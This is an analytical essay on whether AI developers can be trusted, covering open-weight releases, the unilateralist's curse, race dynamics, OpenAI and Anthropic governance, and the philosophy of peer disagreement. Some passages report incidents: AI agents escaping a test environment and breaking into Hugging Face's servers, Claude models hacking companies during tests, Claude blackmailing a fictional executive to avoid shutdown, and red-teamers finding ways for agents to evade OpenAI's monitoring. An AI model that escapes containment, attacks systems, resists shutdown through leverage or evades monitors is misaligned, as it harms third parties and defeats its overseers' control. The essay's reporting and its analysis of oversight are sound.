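By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and only months behind the strongest closed ones. If anyone can already download a Chinese model as good at hacking as the one an American company wants to release, the American release adds little danger, and holding it back mostly deprives people of an alternative.

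*Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes Zuckerberg's criticism of American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs". He wants the United States to lead in open models by removing obstacles, such as the extra limits on what data American companies can train on. He opposes banning foreign open models, arguing that a ban would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate power at home. He also defends distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that do this to American models, and Anthropic has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of it. Meta has struggled to keep up with its American rivals, so it would benefit from a right to train on their models' outputs, though that doesn't make Zuckerberg wrong about the principle.

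The Chinese models are a good reason to release something no more dangerous than what is already available, but a much weaker reason to release something better. People also draw opposite conclusions about trust from these models. Zuckerberg wants the leading systems to "encode our values" and fears that authoritarian countries will get ahead if America holds back. Chaudhry feared that authoritarian states would use whatever America released. Both distrust the same governments, but they disagree about whether those governments gain more from American openness or from American delay.

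Measuring each release only against the latest models also hides cumulative increases in harm. If every new release leads to 2% more successful attacks than the one before, each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, but after 20 releases there will be almost 50% more successful attacks than at the start. To detect this, an analyst has to compare each release with the models available at a fixed earlier date as well as with the latest ones.

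### The unilateralist's curse

The baseline also depends on the developer most willing to release model weights. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this kind of problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. Even if they all mean well, the action goes ahead if the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them has badly overestimated the action's value.

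Suppose n developers each have a version of a model that is too dangerous to release. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Developers | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 20% of the time | Each wrong 10% of the time, with some errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 28% |
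| 10 | 65% | 89% | 45% |

This can happen even if none of the developers is vain, but vanity would make it worse. If developers are too sure of their own safety tests and the error rate is really 20%, a release is about as likely with five developers as it would otherwise have been with ten.

In the last column, the developers' errors are no longer independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flaw in a shared test causes every developer to make the same mistake at once, and that each developer also makes enough separate mistakes to be wrong 10% of the time overall. The chance of a bad release falls because the mistakes now tend to coincide instead of being spread across many occasions. If the developers shared all their errors, the chance would stay at 10% regardless of how many developers there were.

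But shared errors also make consultation less useful. If five developers with independent errors agreed to release only when a majority thought the model safe, the chance of a bad release would fall from 41% to under 1%. With the shared flaw, a vote could not reduce that chance below 5%, because all five would vote for release whenever the flaw misled them. Developers who read the same papers and run the same tests could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

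Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to the group more than their own judgement suggests, for example by discussing the decision or voting on it. Meta has taken a step that looks similar by giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This might lower Meta's own error rate, but it doesn't affect other developers, so most of the curse remains. Zuckerberg also suggests an industry-wide version, which would do more, at least if Chinese developers joined.

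The same arithmetic applies to restrictions that one actor can impose alone. If ten authorities can each block a safe model worldwide, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. The American export order that shut down Mythos 5 in June came close to such a worldwide block. Most restrictions are less powerful. For example, a developer that keeps its own weights private can't stop nine others from publishing theirs.

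Mistaken restrictions are also easier to correct than mistaken releases. The government lifted its June order within three weeks, whereas a release is permanent. That is a reason to worry more about one party releasing a model alone than about one party blocking it, though delay can also do permanent harm, for instance if attackers exploit a flaw that the blocked model would have found. An industry-wide body would therefore have to guard against both mistakes. It would change nothing if any one member could approve a release, and it would block many safe models if every member had a veto.

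## How AI developers judge their own trustworthiness

A developer deciding whether to release a model has already decided that it should be the one building it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have often written about that decision, sometimes in private emails that became public years later. Their descriptions of themselves depended partly on whom they were writing to and what they wanted.

### The OpenAI founders' emails

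On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails from Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts.

That November Altman proposed requiring the new organisation's board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders, so the founders would choose the people meant to restrain them.

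By 2017 OpenAI's founders wanted a for-profit company and were arguing about who would run it. Musk wrote in September that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. A week later Sutskever and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", objecting that Musk's terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do). *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces the email in full.

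Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that he didn't want such control. They expected him to keep it "despite current intent to the contrary", though they didn't accuse him of lying. They pointed out that he insisted on being this company's chief executive even though he said he hated being one. Musk also feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared the fear, and replied that it would therefore be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

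This argument works even if Musk was sincere, because it treats his assurance as a prediction about how he would behave once he had the power. Sutskever and Brockman were nearly as hard on Altman and themselves. They told Altman that they hadn't fully trusted his judgement and asked whether AGI was his main motivation. They also admitted that hopes of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control, and that they had kept quiet for fear of losing their partners. Few people in the studies of influence identified so specifically what had swayed them. Musk replied to their message nine minutes later, saying he'd had enough.

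Brockman was more confident on January 31, 2018, when Musk was threatening to withdraw almost entirely. He wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was the "moral high ground" and that to keep it, they should try their best to remain a non-profit. He also believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least broadly, within three years.

That last claim can be checked against later events, which is rare for statements of this kind. More than five years later, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) stated that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. As for remaining a non-profit, OpenAI announced in March 2019 a profit-making arm controlled by the non-profit. But Brockman was trying to keep a major donor, so he may have sounded surer than he was.

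OpenAI published these emails to defend itself against Musk, and it chose which ones to include. They make him look eager for control, as OpenAI presumably intended. Publishing the doubts about Altman is harder to explain as self-serving, since he was running the company at the time.

Altman described OpenAI as a protection against concentrated power. In a February 2023 text to Musk, he wrote that OpenAI had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was "on a path to have unilateral control over AGI" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). In 2017, two of his co-founders had seen a danger of such control in the plans for OpenAI itself.

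### Altman's remark in 2023

Altman sounded humbler in public that June. According to Analytics India Magazine, the journalist Emily Chang told him at a Bloomberg summit that he had an incredible amount of power and asked why anyone should trust him. "You shouldn't," he replied. According to Fast Company Middle East, he went on to say that "no one person should be trusted here", that he had no super-voting shares (which carry extra votes) and that the board could fire him. Mohamed (2023) reported the remark on June 22 in *OpenAI CEO Says No One Person Should Be Trusted On AI Technology*.

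OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts that he returned within days, after a new board had replaced the one that fired him. At Davos in January 2024, when reminded of his earlier remark that the board could fire him, he said, "The board did that" (Fortune (2024)). The directors may have been wrong to fire him, so his return doesn't prove that he was untrustworthy. But he had cited their power to fire him as a reason for people to feel reassured, and when they used it, they couldn't keep him out.

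"No one person" is also easy to say because it applies to everybody. Pronin's students could accept that people in general are biased and still rate themselves as less biased than others. In the same month as the Bloomberg interview, Altman said he wouldn't take OpenAI public soon because investors might view some of its decisions about superintelligence "very strangely" (Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*). He accepted that a board could overrule him but didn't want shareholders to have that power. Keeping the company private may have been wise, since shareholders usually want profits, but it also left more of the decisions to him.

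By the time of the firing, Sutskever doubted Altman again. beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, an extract from a profile, describes memos in which Sutskever seemed worried about entrusting the technology to someone who "just tells people what they want to hear". He also thought people who end up in such positions are often interested in power. If so, the leaders of AI developers may be riskier to trust than people chosen at random, however trustworthy they consider themselves.

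### Anthropic's case for building frontier models

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and started a competitor. Their argument in *Core views* runs roughly like this:

1. Very powerful AI may arrive within a decade, and nobody knows how to make it safe.
2. The worst problems may appear only in the most capable models, and some safety methods work only on large ones.
3. So some organisation has to work with frontier models and also put safety first.
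4. *Anthropic can be that organisation, and commercial pressure won't change its priorities.*

The essay's fourth premise, which is mostly implicit, concerns trust. Anthropic offers some evidence for it. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, but didn't release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally kept quiet about its methods for making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field. These choices probably required some sacrifice, which makes them better evidence than a promise.

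Anthropic also admits in the essay that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". It was doubting its forecast that AI would advance quickly, not its fitness to build AI.

In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, the researcher Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it barely discusses anyone's incentives. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, so a claim that they would resist needs much more justification. He also wanted to know how Anthropic's existence would affect other laboratories.

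Anthropic gave a shorter version of its case in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the company's position as "peculiar" because it develops a technology that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. Anthropic calls this a "calculated bet" (quoted in Lawfare). If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic thinks it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

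Altman's 2015 email about Google had the same form. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to develop powerful AI first, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI in 2023. They could all have been right if each new company was more careful than the ones before it. But each also added a competitor, and a company that enters the field to make AI development safer may lead the others to speed up.

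### Amodei on AI companies as a danger

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about AI's dangers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranks those who might use AI to seize power. "It is somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company," he writes, before naming AI companies as the next tier of risk. They control large data centres and have the most expertise, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could "brainwash" through their products. He thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough.

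Amodei goes further than Altman's remark by describing how a company like his could do harm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also quotes him on the "trap" that there is so much money in AI that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all. Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

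AI companies come fourth on Amodei's list, below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this "curious" and suspected that Amodei was limited in what he could say, and perhaps in what he let himself think. Amodei's reason for the order was that companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. That may be a good reason, but an executive who underestimated the danger from his own industry would also find it convincing.

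The particular conduct Amodei criticises is usually that of other companies. He writes that some have been disturbingly negligent about the sexualisation of children in their models, which makes him doubt that they will handle worse dangers. He also complains that some developers, unlike Anthropic, have not installed filters against biological weapons. Both complaints may be fair. Anthropic has also published embarrassing findings about itself, including that in a test Claude blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down.

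By June, Amodei's conclusion was firmer. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI would soon be so capable that he worried it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to be able to block those that posed unacceptable risks.

### Bias, sound judgment or self-interest

Suppose a chief executive says her company is more careful than its rivals. She might say so because she overrates it, because it really is more careful, or because she wants customers, recruits and lenient regulators. The statement would be the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to tell which explanations are true. More than one may be, since a careful company can still exaggerate how careful it is.

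The motives behind statements of self-doubt are also hard to determine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may warn about AI companies because he is worried, or because a company looks more trustworthy when it admits its dangers.

A company's spending on precautions is better evidence. Amodei reports that the filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. A company that only wanted to look safe could probably find something cheaper. But the expense can't show that Anthropic is right about its rivals, because a company that overrates itself might be just as willing to pay it.

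Researchers could learn more by asking the staff of five developers to rank all five for safety. If every group put its own employer first, at least four of the five groups would be wrong. The rankings wouldn't show which group, if any, was right.

Outsiders have rated AI developers less favorably than the developers rate themselves. The Pew Research Center's 2025 report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that 59% of American adults and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Experts at universities were more doubtful than experts at private companies. That difference could come from a self–other gap, but company experts may also know more about what companies do, or people who distrust companies may avoid working for them. The question covered companies in general, so the answers aren't ratings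 of Anthropic or OpenAI.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former directors of OpenAI, argued in 2024 that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024). They knew more than the public did, but they had lost their board seats after trying to remove Sam Altman, so they too had something at stake.

### How a mistaken comparison can start a race

A developer's opinion of its rivals matters most when it has to choose between speed and caution. Suppose two developers are racing to build the first superintelligent system, and the winner's system may cause a disaster. One developer thinks its own system would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 20% chance, and that the two are equally likely to win. It wants only to avoid a disaster.

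*expected risk = chance of winning × own risk + chance of losing × rival's risk*

With even odds of winning, the expected risk is 12.5%. The developer could move faster by cutting some of its safety tests, which would raise its chance of winning to 60% and its own risk to 7%. The expected risk would then be 0.6 × 7% + 0.4 × 20%, or 12.2%. So the developer cuts the tests and sincerely believes that cutting them has made the world safer.

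Now suppose the rival is in fact just as careful. The risk was only 5%, and the first developer's haste raises it to 6.2%. If the rival has the same low opinion of the first developer, the rival will hurry too, which makes the odds even again but raises the risk to 7%.

The table gives the risk for each combination, assuming that haste adds two percentage points to either developer's risk.

| The developer | Believed risk if the rival is careful | Believed risk if the rival hurries | Actual risk if the rival is careful | Actual risk if the rival hurries |
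|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays careful | 12.5% | 15.2% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Hurries | 12.2% | 14.5% | 6.2% | 7.0% |

Given its beliefs, the developer should hurry whatever its rival does, even though the actual risks make staying careful the better choice either way. In January 2018 Brockman wanted OpenAI to make clear that it wouldn't destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race", but neither developer here would think it was breaking that promise by hurrying.

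With these numbers, the developer hurries only if it puts its rival's risk above 17%, more than three times its own, so a mild self–other gap wouldn't be enough. If haste raised its own risk to 6% instead of 7%, it would hurry at any estimate above 11%. A developer that hurries isn't necessarily biased, because hurrying is the right choice if the rival's risk really is 20%.

The same figures apply to the decision to enter the race. Suppose the rival would otherwise be alone, and a second developer makes both hurry. The newcomer thinks it is reducing the risk from 20% to 14.5%, but if the two are equally careful, it is raising the risk from 5% to 7%. Anthropic's bet therefore depends heavily on whether its rivals are as careless as it thinks and on how much its presence makes them hurry. Its current objection to a pause rests on a similar comparison. The New Republic quotes it as saying that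 "the least cautious actors" might catch up.

The best-known model of such a race is Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the best combination of skill and haste wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. All teams also have the same level of *enmity*, which is how much they mind another team winning. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

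Armstrong and his co-authors found that more enmity between teams and a larger number of teams can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities can also increase it. For example, a team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety.

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams with no enmity have no reason to skimp on precautions, because a safe victory by any team is equally good. The two developers in the example have no enmity either, but they hurry because each believes the other is more dangerous. The model doesn't include this kind of distrust, since it assumes that everyone knows how precautions affect risk and that the relation is the same for every team. Such distrust has much the same effect as enmity. A regulator who sees both companies cutting their tests couldn't easily tell whether they want to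 win for their own sake or to protect the world from each other.

### Safeguards for outsiders and not for insiders

How developers use their own models is also some evidence of whom they trust. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. They broke into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed to complete the test. OpenAI said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled", and its own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' actions. Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests run without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

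Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports a briefing about these incidents by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Chan said that models running inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought the missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but didn't name any. He also doubted that the tests developers publish before releasing a model reflect how they have been using it. A few days later, Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argued that safeguards should cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

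A developer testing whether a model can break into a network has good reason to switch off its refusals, because a model that refuses will look harmless. That reason does not justify switching off monitoring. Someone has to watch a model more closely when it is free to attack, and the test environment has to contain it.

Organisations that want Anthropic's less restricted models for security work now generally have to let it keep records of what they do. Its own staff ran security tests without the monitoring it applies to the public. We would expect people who feel sure of themselves to make this sort of exemption, but the staff may also have been in a hurry, or not have thought of a test as real use. Both companies overestimated their ability to contain their models, and these incidents could happen without anyone at either company having bad intentions.

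### Which checks developers accept

Developers' statements can't settle who is trustworthy, so it helps to look at what they let other people stop them from doing. Anthropic's main internal check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission. Amodei cites it as an example of the separation of powers that AI companies need. After OpenAI's board crisis, he told Time that Anthropic's checks and balances made it "much harder for something like that to happen". But he was talking about avoiding a similar crisis, which a company can do by making its chief executive hard to remove.

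Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 set out who will control the company. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), a trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

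This protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want to drop expensive safeguards, but it also prevents shareholders from stopping the founders if the founders want to drop them. Sutskever and Brockman's question to Musk about what he could do if his intentions changed also applies to the founders. They could do less than Musk could have under his terms, because there are seven of them and they don't choose most of the directors. However, although the trust's powers have no end date, they can be amended.

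OpenAI's history shows the danger of relying too much on such structures. Fan and Nguyen, in a law journal article on the governance of AI companies, note that OpenAI cited safety concerns to justify combining a non-profit with a for-profit company, and that this arrangement led to friction on the board and Altman's removal.

Anthropic has also asked for government checks, but the details have varied. In his June essay, Amodei wanted testing done by a government agency or by private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that this draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only if it proved to a court that a catastrophe was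 imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The draft is weaker than the June essay on licences and on the grounds for blocking a model. Safety advocates also thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic might have been protecting itself, or offering what it thought Congress would pass. The court hearing also has a respectable purpose, as Amodei had asked in June for protection against political favouritism, and the government had shut down two of Anthropic's models that month. Even so, Anthropic was privately proposing to make it hard for the government to intervene, although it thinks AI can't safely be left to companies.

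A check can also depend on the staff who deal with outsiders. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Kelvin Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company didn't specify what the researchers had done.

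Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. They also feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

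The published evidence doesn't show who is right. A developer needs to protect its secrets, including some that would help attackers, and a well-meaning employee can break a reasonable rule. But OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and decided the penalty, and outsiders can't see the evidence. If it punished people for being too open with an evaluator, it could sincerely have believed it was only protecting confidential information.

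OpenAI did let outsiders look for flaws in its precautions. On October 22, 2026, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reports three weeks of tests by one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and learned that one major kind of training wasn't being monitored at all when they began. OpenAI says it now monitors that kind of training for every model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It was acting on METR's criticism in the same month that it fired a researcher who says he was dismissed over how he had talked to METR.

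## When trusting oneself more than others is justified, and what can check it

Some people and organisations are more trustworthy than others, and some of them recognise this, so a developer accused of overrating itself can answer that the accusation doesn't prove it wrong. If ten companies each call themselves the most careful, one of them is right unless there is a tie, even if they all say so out of vanity. Lyons found that most people who felt less susceptible to false news than others really were.

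### What a biased origin proves

Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't have to discredit it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and supports the belief, since Owen is usually a boy's name. In the same way, an engineer may trust her company because she saw it delay a profitable release after a failed safety test. But if she trusts it just because she works there, she would have trusted a reckless employer too.

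Learning that her trust has an irrelevant cause may not give her a reason to become less confident. The philosopher Joshua Schechter discusses a view, defended by Adam Elga, on which such a cause matters only to the extent that it suggests she fell short of her own standards of reasoning. On this view, if she has good evidence and has weighed it properly, it makes no difference that luck led her to the evidence.

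The accusation of bias has more force when the belief is all the evidence there is. How much a belief tells us depends on how much likelier people are to hold it when it is true than when it is false:

*odds after hearing the belief = odds before × (chance of the belief if true ÷ chance of the belief if false)*

Suppose that 60% of developers are fit to hold a dangerous model. Nearly all the fit ones (99%) sincerely believe they are fit, but so do 95% of the unfit ones. Learning that a developer believes it is fit should raise our confidence from 60% to only 61%. Even a rather poor outside review would change our confidence more. If it passed 90% of fit developers and 30% of unfit ones, a pass would raise our confidence from 60% to 82%, and a fail would lower it to 18%.

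Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish learning that a faculty is unreliable, meaning that it tracks the truth poorly, from learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to be wrong. A compass that points in random directions is useless, but one that always points south is as good as a normal one because its reading can be reversed. In the example above, a developer's confidence in itself is like the random compass. It gives critics almost no reason to trust the developer and no reason to distrust it. Critics would need evidence that unfit developers are more confident than fit ones to treat self-confidence as a bad sign.

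Someone who accepts all this about people in general may still think she is an exception. In *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, Elga (2003) considers three excuses for thinking so. One is that the evidence is merely statistical, but a pilot who learns that altimeters tend to read too high should lower his estimate of his own altitude. Another is that people just choose flattering criteria, as when cautious drivers count caution as good driving. That explains some of the findings, but people also overestimate how fast they will recover from an illness, where they can't choose the criterion.

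Or she might say that the research covered students, not people like her, and AI developers could say the same. But Elga points to managers who overrated their managerial abilities and to a survey in which 94% of college professors said they did above-average work, so it would be surprising if AI developers were an exception.

### Disagreeing with an equal

Two developers can have much the same evidence about AI risk and still disagree about which of them deserves more trust. Philosophers call someone your *epistemic peer* if you consider them as good as you at judging the question at hand. Elga argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) that you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own.

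The standard example comes from *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (Christensen, 2011). Two friends have split restaurant bills in their heads many times. When they disagreed, they checked with a calculator, and each was right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. Even philosophers who generally favour sticking to one's opinion tend to agree that neither friend should be much more confident in their own figure than in the other's.

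Christensen argues that when you decide how seriously to take someone's disagreement, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led you to your own view. He calls this principle Independence. Without it, you could reason that because you are right, anyone who disagrees with you must be wrong. A person with no expertise could dismiss any number of experts this way.

Elga objects that if people give their own judgment extra weight, they could come to think they are better judges than others without any new evidence. Suppose two equally good safety reviewers disagree about whether each of ten models is safe, and nobody ever finds out who was right. If each reviewer gives her own verdicts a 70% chance of being right, she will expect to have been right about seven models and may conclude that she is the better reviewer. But they can't both have been right about seven, because only one of them can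 be right about each model.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks giving a peer's opinion equal weight is unfair to the person who got it right. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. One reviewer says 20% and her peer says 80%. If they split the difference at 50%, the reviewer who made no mistake moves as far as the one who misread the evidence. Christensen replies that her peer still has another reason to revise his opinion, which is the original evidence he misread. She has responded rationally to new evidence that happened to be misleading.

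*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to Christensen's principle and proposes a revised version. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, it is still unsettled whether evidence of our own fallibility should change our beliefs about the original question at all.

Equal weight also seems to require people to suspend judgment about almost everything controversial. McGlynn (2007) recounts Elga's reply that opponents in messy real disputes rarely consider each other peers. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and education, but they also disagree about so many related questions that Ann doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about this one.

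This lets Ann keep her convictions, but it would also let a developer dismiss nearly all its critics. People who disagree with the developer about releasing a model usually also disagree with it about the risks, the tests and the competition. The friends in the restaurant could use a calculator to establish that they were equals. Developers have few settled cases to compare, so they have less reason to think themselves superior than they may feel.

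Another of Christensen's examples shows why an outside opinion can be worth having even if the outsider is no cleverer. He imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing, with a 50% chance that he got the drug rather than a placebo. Everyone else can ignore that chance when they solve an algebra problem, but he can't. Asking himself how clearly he seems to be thinking won't help, but he can check his answer against someone else's.

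That check can also increase his confidence. If he is 92% sure of something after allowing for his own mistakes, and an equally able friend has independently become 91% sure, he should end up more than 92% sure. A developer that invites outsiders to test its claims may therefore gain a better reason to trust itself.

### Distrusting one's reasons for taking power

A person's judgment may deserve the most suspicion when she concludes that she should be in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued this in two essays in October 2008. The first, *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, gives an evolutionary explanation, which he summarises in the second, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. Humans may have evolved to start revolutions in the sincere belief that they are morally superior to the corrupt people in power, and then to become corrupt once they hold power. They don't plan this,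 but behave this way because ancestors who did so left more descendants.

The evolutionary story is speculative, and one commenter asked Yudkowsky to consider whether people in power are more corrupt than everybody else. But his practical argument depends only on the weaker premise that people who would misuse power often feel righteous before they get it. If so, your sense that seizing power would be good for everyone is weak evidence that it would be.

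Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that things really would be better with the speaker in charge. Someone who says this is relying on the very judgment that is in question. He therefore recommends a rule, "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe". He defends the rule by its consequences, arguing that people who allow themselves exceptions will make too many. He also accepts that minds that exaggerated the harm of helping themselves would need the opposite rule, so the case for his rule depends on which way people err.

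The rule is narrow because it forbids only cheating. A developer that becomes very powerful by selling a better product hasn't broken it. Lord Acton's advice to the historian Mandell Creighton covers such cases better. Creighton wanted historians to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton answered in a letter of April 1887, reproduced in Econlib's *The Acton Creighton Correspondence*, that any presumption should go against holders of power, "increasing as the power increases". The most capable developer should therefore have to provide the most evidence, though it isn't necessarily the worst one.

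Leaving the decisions to an AI would not remove the problem of whom to trust, because people would still have to decide who builds the system and what it should aim for. Yudkowsky saw corruption by power as a specific human adaptation, so he thought a well-designed AI would not be corrupted. Some commenters replied that competition among AI systems could favour the more self-serving ones.

### Three questions for anyone who asks for trust

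These arguments suggest a practical test:

1. Would a rival with the same evidence say the same of itself?
2. Can an outsider check the evidence?
3. Would the rule still look fair if someone else held the power?

A claim can't help anyone choose between two rivals if both would make it. Evidence that an outsider can check is useful even if the person presenting it is vain. Someone who judges a rule by imagining another person in charge can't rely on her own good character to make a bad rule safe.

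A developer may want to choose who can use its best model because it believes it cares more about safety than its competitors do. Its competitors would say the same about themselves. But there would be good reason to trust the developer more if it had evidence they couldn't match, such as a record of accepting costly delays for safety or a critical outside audit that it published in full. It should also imagine the competitor it trusts least having the same right to turn customers away without explanation. If it would then want customers to have an appeals process, it should offer one itself.

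A government is partly right if it says that it serves the public while companies serve their shareholders, and voters can remove a government. But officials in rival countries also say that they serve the public, and voters can't judge a secret list of trusted partners. Inspectors from outside the responsible agency could check the list without publishing it. To judge whether the list is fair, officials should imagine their opponents winning the next election and inheriting it. In a democracy, their opponents will probably inherit it eventually.

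The test applies even to an advocate of open weights, who wants to give power away, because she is asking people to rely on her judgment that those who download a model will do more good than harm. Supporters of restriction make a similar claim about their approved partners. Outsiders could check both claims against records of repairs and leaks. The advocate should also ask whether she would let *any* developer, even one she thinks is reckless, publish any model it considers safe. If not, she already supports a kind of restriction, since she wants someone other than the developer to have a say.

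A safety campaigner who wants a pause in AI development can say that, unlike the developers, she doesn't profit from AI. The developers can reply that she depends on donations and attention, which alarm tends to attract. Outsiders can check her forecasts more easily than her motives, as long as she makes the forecasts precise enough to be wrong. She should also imagine a government she despises enforcing the pause and deciding which research is dangerous. She may still want a pause, but she will probably want international inspections too.

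Passing the test doesn't prove anyone is trustworthy, and a careful newcomer may fail it because outsiders have no record to check. People may also judge themselves too generously when they answer the questions, so it is better to let an opponent answer them too.

### Teaching people about their own weaknesses

Telling people that they are biased usually isn't enough to correct the bias. Most students in the experiment by Pronin and colleagues stood by their flattering self-ratings even after reading about the better-than-average effect. Elga was persuaded by this kind of research, and he lowered his opinion of his abilities while he was in his office with the evidence in front of him. The effect disappeared as soon as he had to cook dinner, write a paper or see a friend. By contrast, he says he would easily correct his own estimates if he learned that people overestimate how long they spend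 in lifts.

Similarly, Christensen said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he suspects he is a bit more confident in his view of disagreement than the view implies he should be, given how many good philosophers reject it.

A demonstration may work better than a warning. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues tried to teach people to resist advertisements that rely on bogus authority, such as an actor posing as an expert. In their first study, training made these advertisements less persuasive and those with genuine experts more persuasive, so participants had learned to tell the two apart rather than to distrust everything. In the second, the resistance carried over to advertisements they hadn't seen in training, lasted beyond the training session and appeared outside the laboratory.

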